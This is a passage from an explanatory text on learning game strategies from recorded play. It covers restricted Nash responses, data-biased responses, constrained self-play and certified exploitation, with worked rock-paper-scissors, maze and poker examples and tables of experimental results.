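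Lu and colleagues found more generally that constraints do less harm in adversarial games, where the best strategy may already be a mixture. But the benefit depends on what the recorded players did. The equilibrium in the billing game is also a mixture, but when η was 1, a reference that audits only 2% of bills raised the share of bills the supplier padded from 25% to 80%.

The theory for CED requires that the data include every action in every state and that the current state and the players' actions fully determine the next state. Under these conditions, Lu and colleagues prove that CED converges to a stationary point, where its updates no longer change the strategies. They also prove that the minimising player's policy at that point has the property of a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium. This guarantee covers only that player, so finding both strategies would require running the method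 again with the roles reversed.

Because the theorem assumes full coverage, it doesn't show that a constraint can make up for missing deviations. The experiments provide some evidence on incomplete data. In matrix games, a tree-structured game and a football game with no fixed end, CED found an equilibrium policy for the minimising player when coverage was full. When coverage was uneven, it could still gradually improve on the recorded behaviour. It also reached a significantly lower NashConv than an existing pessimistic method. In a large combat game between two teams of robots, a neural-network version outperformed both behaviour cloning and offline self-play.

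## How far should a player exploit an opponent known only from records?

A player who expects to meet one particular opponent can often earn more by exploiting that opponent than by playing an equilibrium strategy. In the billing game, the supplier's equilibrium strategy earns 1.5 on average against any buyer. Padding every bill would earn 2.94 on average against a buyer who audits only 2% of bills, but nothing if that buyer started auditing every bill.

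The methods in this section learn the opponent's strategy from records, but they have access to the game's rules or an accurate simulator. The opponent's behaviour is therefore uncertain, but the payoffs are not.

### Four games of rock-paper-scissors

Suppose an opponent's record contains four games of rock-paper-scissors, in which they chose Rock twice and Paper and Scissors once each. A model that copies these frequencies chooses Rock half the time. The best response to it is always Paper, which wins 0.25 per game on average if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

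Four games can't be divided evenly among three actions, so even a balanced player would appear to have a favourite. The real opponent might prefer Scissors, choosing it half the time and Rock and Paper a quarter of the time each. Such a player produces this record about 9% of the time, and always choosing Paper against them loses an average of 0.25 per game.

| Strategy | Against the model | Against the Scissors player | Against the worst opponent |
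|---|---|---|---|
| Each action a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock one third, Paper two thirds | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.33 |
| Always Paper | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1 |

The middle strategy keeps two thirds of the gain against the model and has a third of the worst-case loss. A player could get the same worst case by choosing Paper in a third of games and playing the equilibrium in the rest, but would gain only 0.08.

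### The restricted Nash response

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) found strategies like the middle one by solving a modified game. At the start of each game, a hidden coin flip determines whether the opponent must follow the model, which happens with probability p, or can play whatever hurts the player most. The player's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response.

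In the example, the response is the equilibrium strategy when p is below 2/3, the middle strategy when p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always playing Paper when p is above 8/9.

Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the response does. Let v be the value of the game and ε the response's exploitability, the most its earnings can fall short of v.

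1. The free opponent holds the response to v − ε.
2. Any other strategy with exploitability of at most ε earns at least v − ε against that same free opponent.
3. If the other strategy also earned more against the model, it would earn more in the modified game as a whole. That is impossible, because the response is already the best strategy there.

Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, add a limit on the risk:

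exploitability ≤ (gain against the model) × p/(1 − p).

This follows because the player could always play an equilibrium strategy, which earns at least v against both kinds of opponent. The limit holds even if the model is wrong. At p = 0.5, exploitability can't exceed the gain the model predicts, and in Leduc poker it rarely reached a tenth of that gain.

Johanson and colleagues tested their method on two-player limit Texas hold'em. They modelled seven poker programs, typically from 5 million hands each, and computed a best response and a restricted Nash response to each model. They chose p so that a worst-case opponent could win about 100 millibets per hand in a simplified version of the game. A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 per hand. Each response played all seven programs and an approximate equilibrium player. The table gives winnings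 in millibets per hand for four of the programs.

| Program modelled | Best response: against it | Best response: average | Restricted response: against it | Restricted response: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |

The program A60 is very weak, yet it beat every best response designed for a different program. The restricted responses did much better against programs they were not designed to beat. Their averages were close to the equilibrium player's 56, so most of their advantage over an equilibrium strategy came from playing their intended opponent.

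### The data-biased response

With millions of hands, the main danger was meeting a different opponent. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) studied what happens when the model of the opponent is poor. Their opponent was Orange, an aggressive program close to equilibrium. No strategy in their simplified game could win more than 28 millibets per game from it.

They built models from between 100 and 1 million games. With fewer than 100,000 games, raising p made the restricted Nash response more exploitable and less profitable against the real Orange, so it did worse than an equilibrium strategy. Even with 1 million games, high values of p raised winnings against the model but lowered them against Orange.

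A single p is the wrong measure of confidence, because some decisions come up in every game and others almost never. The model also has to include guesses for decisions that never appear in the record, and for these Johanson and Bowling assumed that Orange would call.

The data-biased response sets a separate p at each decision point, based on n, the number of times the opponent acted there. Where n is zero, the opponent is free to choose any action, so the model includes no guess about its play. Johanson and Bowling tried four rules for calculating p from n, each multiplied by a maximum confidence P_max. The table shows p when P_max is 1.

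| Rule | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10-Step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0–10 Linear | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1-Curve, n/(1 + n) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |

The 1-Step rule still overfitted because, if Orange raised the only time it reached some decision point, it predicts that Orange always raises there. The other three rules did not overfit, even with P_max at 1. With only 100 or 1,000 games, responses using the linear rule gained very little, but were only slightly more exploitable than an equilibrium strategy as long as P_max was below 1.

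The results also depended on whom Orange had played in the recorded games. Games that Orange played against itself were useless for the restricted Nash response because they left out situations that Orange avoids. The data-biased response could still use them, but it did better with games against a player who never folded, which led Orange into more situations.

### How this resembles a count-based penalty

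In a game with one decision, the data-biased response maximises p times a strategy's value against the model plus 1 − p times its worst-case value. With the curve rule n/(s + n), where s is a constant, this equals

(value against the model) − s/(s + n) × (value against the model − worst-case value).

The second term is a penalty that shrinks as the number of records grows, like the one in a lower confidence bound. In rock-paper-scissors with four games and s = 1, the penalty is 0.1 for the middle strategy and 0.25 for always choosing Paper. Their penalised values are 0.07 and 0, so the player chooses the middle strategy.

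Johanson and Bowling proved that this rule has a Bayesian interpretation. It is equivalent to adding s imaginary observations at each decision point and letting an adversary choose which actions they record. A single imaginary observation has a large effect when there are four real ones and almost none when there are a thousand.

However, the penalty shrinks as 1/n, while the error in a recorded frequency shrinks only as 1/√n. With a fixed s, the penalty eventually becomes smaller than the typical sampling error, so it isn't a confidence bound.

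More records also don't guarantee an accurate model. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) reports that existing methods can fail to model an opponent with a fixed strategy even in small two-player games. Johanson and Bowling's records had the advantage of showing both players' cards, which poker players normally don't reveal when someone folds.

### The worst opponent that fits the data

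Wu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games*, apply a similar idea to games too large to solve exactly. They look for the policy π with the best result against the worst opponent consistent with the dataset D:

max over π of min over μ of J(π, μ), where μ must match the real opponent wherever D records them.

J(π, μ) is the player's expected return, and the opponent's policy μ may do anything in unrecorded situations. In principle, this objective is the data-biased response with the 1-Step rule and P_max = 1, because the opponent follows the recorded behaviour wherever it exists and minimises the player's return everywhere else.

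Ordinary offline methods would keep the player close to recorded situations. Wu and colleagues argue that this is too cautious when the player can train in the real game. In their view, the player should leave the recorded situations if the worst possible result outside them is better than the result within them. They call this risk-free deviation.

In the maze example, a player and an opponent race to reach an exit. Whoever reaches one first wins its reward, and the other loses the same amount. The player can head for exits worth 1, 16 or 256, with the larger rewards further away, while the opponent can head for exits worth 4 or 64.

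In every recorded game of the first test, the player heads for the exit worth 256 and the opponent reaches the exit worth 64 first. A model that copies the opponent therefore always heads for the exit worth 64, which would give the player enough time to reach the exit worth 16. But when the player heads for 16, the real opponent takes the exit worth 4, so the player loses 4. If the player repeats the recorded plan, it loses 64. The exit worth 1 does not appear in the data, but the player can reach it whatever the opponent does, so going there is a risk-free deviation.

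In the second test, the opponent always heads for 64, and the records include games in which the player went for 16 and won. The player can now take the 16, while a player who ignores the records and prepares for any opponent settles for 1.

"Risk-free" applies only to an opponent who keeps behaving as recorded. If the second opponent learned to take the exit worth 4, going for 16 would lose. A restricted Nash response with p below 1 allows for such a change, because it assumes the opponent is sometimes free to depart from the recorded behavior, even in familiar situations.

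### Constrained Self-Play

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Constrained Self-Play (CSP), trains the player's policy π alongside a stand-in opponent μ.

1. The two policies play each other in the real game.
2. The algorithm updates π to raise the player's return.
3. It updates μ to lower that return, with a behaviour-cloning penalty for making the recorded actions less likely.
4. It repeats these steps until the policies settle.

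The penalty is an average over the dataset, so μ is less constrained in situations that make up a small share of the records. This gives CSP some of the caution of a data-biased response. But the penalty, like the one in conservative Q-learning, depends on shares of the data, not on the number of records.

The guarantee assumes that training reaches the best solution and that μ stays within a KL divergence of δ from the real opponent in every recorded state. Wu and colleagues prove that the policy's worst-case return is then close to the best possible, and that the difference disappears when δ is zero. Their proof appears to lose a factor of 1/(1 − γ) when it adds up errors over a game. A direct calculation bounds the difference by

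R √(2δ)/(1 − γ),

where R is the largest possible return in absolute value. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.0001, that is 1.4R, and no two returns can differ by more than 2R. The case for CSP therefore rests mostly on experiments.

CSP chose the right exit in both mazes with the same settings. The table compares it on larger tasks with a best response trained against a clone of the recorded opponent and with self-play that uses no records. The predator-prey rows show rewards from the smallest dataset, 10 games that the opponent played against a random player. The other rows show win rates averaged over four opponents in the MuJoCo physics simulator and five in each Google Football task.

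| Task | CSP | Response to a clone | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, as the prey | −16.7 | −29.8 | −17.6 |
| Predator-prey, as the predators | 34.6 | 21.3 | 29.7 |
| MuJoCo, running past a blocker | 78% | 64% | 56% |
| Football, three against one, defending | 61% | 40% | 30% |
| Football, three against one, attacking | 83% | 75% | 74% |
| Football, run, pass and shoot, defending | 59% | 47% | 46% |
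| Football, counterattack, defending | 84% | 59% | 43% |

In predator-prey, CSP did about as well as a policy trained directly against the real opponent. A policy trained against a clone of the opponent sometimes did worse than self-play, which ignores the records. This happened when it played as the predators, even with 100 games against a strong player. In football, policies trained against the clone did worse against the real opponent than against the clone. CSP did better on average against the real opponent than in training, as one would expect when the stand-in used for training is stronger than the real opponent.

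CSP also beat the restricted Nash response at every p that Wu and colleagues tried in predator-prey. But they describe the opponent in that method as playing an equilibrium strategy with probability 1 − p, whereas Johanson and colleagues let the opponent exploit the player's response. In rock-paper-scissors, always choosing Paper breaks even on average against an equilibrium opponent, so it would be the best response at any p above zero. If the experiment followed the description, it tested a much less cautious method. Wu and colleagues did not compare CSP with the data-biased response, which is closer to their objective.

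### Checking a response before playing it

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, separate what the opponent does from how much the player could lose. Their agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and records the opponent's actions during play. It treats a habit as real only when a confidence interval for its frequency lies clearly away from the equilibrium frequency, and then assumes the smallest deviation from equilibrium that the interval allows. It computes data-biased responses at several levels of p. Before using one, it calculates exactly how much a worst-case opponent could win against it and rejects the response if that amount exceeds a fixed limit. An error in the opponent model can therefore reduce the agent's gains but can't push its expected loss over the limit.

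Against 24 opponents in Leduc, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, the agent was gaining 0.21 per hand after 800 hands. A best response to the real opponents would have gained 1.17. Playing a best response to the model half the time gained slightly more than the agent, 0.23, but a worst-case opponent could have won 2.04 per hand against this strategy. Keeping p at 0.5 throughout gained 0.19 and happened to stay within the budget, so adjusting p added little here beyond the guarantee.

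Small habits took many hands to confirm. When an opponent deviated slightly at many decision points, telling a frequency of 28% from one of 10% took about 1,000 observations, but 800 hands provided only tens of observations for each group of similar decisions. Among 12 such opponents, the agent found something to exploit in one after 800 hands and in seven after 5,000.

Other recent work replaces exact solutions with search or neural networks. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, compute approximate restricted Nash responses in games too large to solve at once. Earlier search methods missed an opponent's later mistakes because they assumed perfect play beyond the moves they examined, whereas this method uses the opponent model there too. *StratFormer* (2026) trains a network to exploit opponents but keeps it closer to equilibrium play when the opponent has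 few weaknesses. How far it deviates from equilibrium therefore depends on how exploitable the opponent is, whereas for a data-biased response it depends on how much evidence there is. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) adapts using earlier hands, and in small poker games it beat flawed opponents while remaining competitive with equilibrium strategies.

Li and Huang's exact check requires a known game that is small enough to search completely. If the check used a simulator learned from records, it could miss a profitable deviation and accept a response that a real opponent could exploit for more than the budget.
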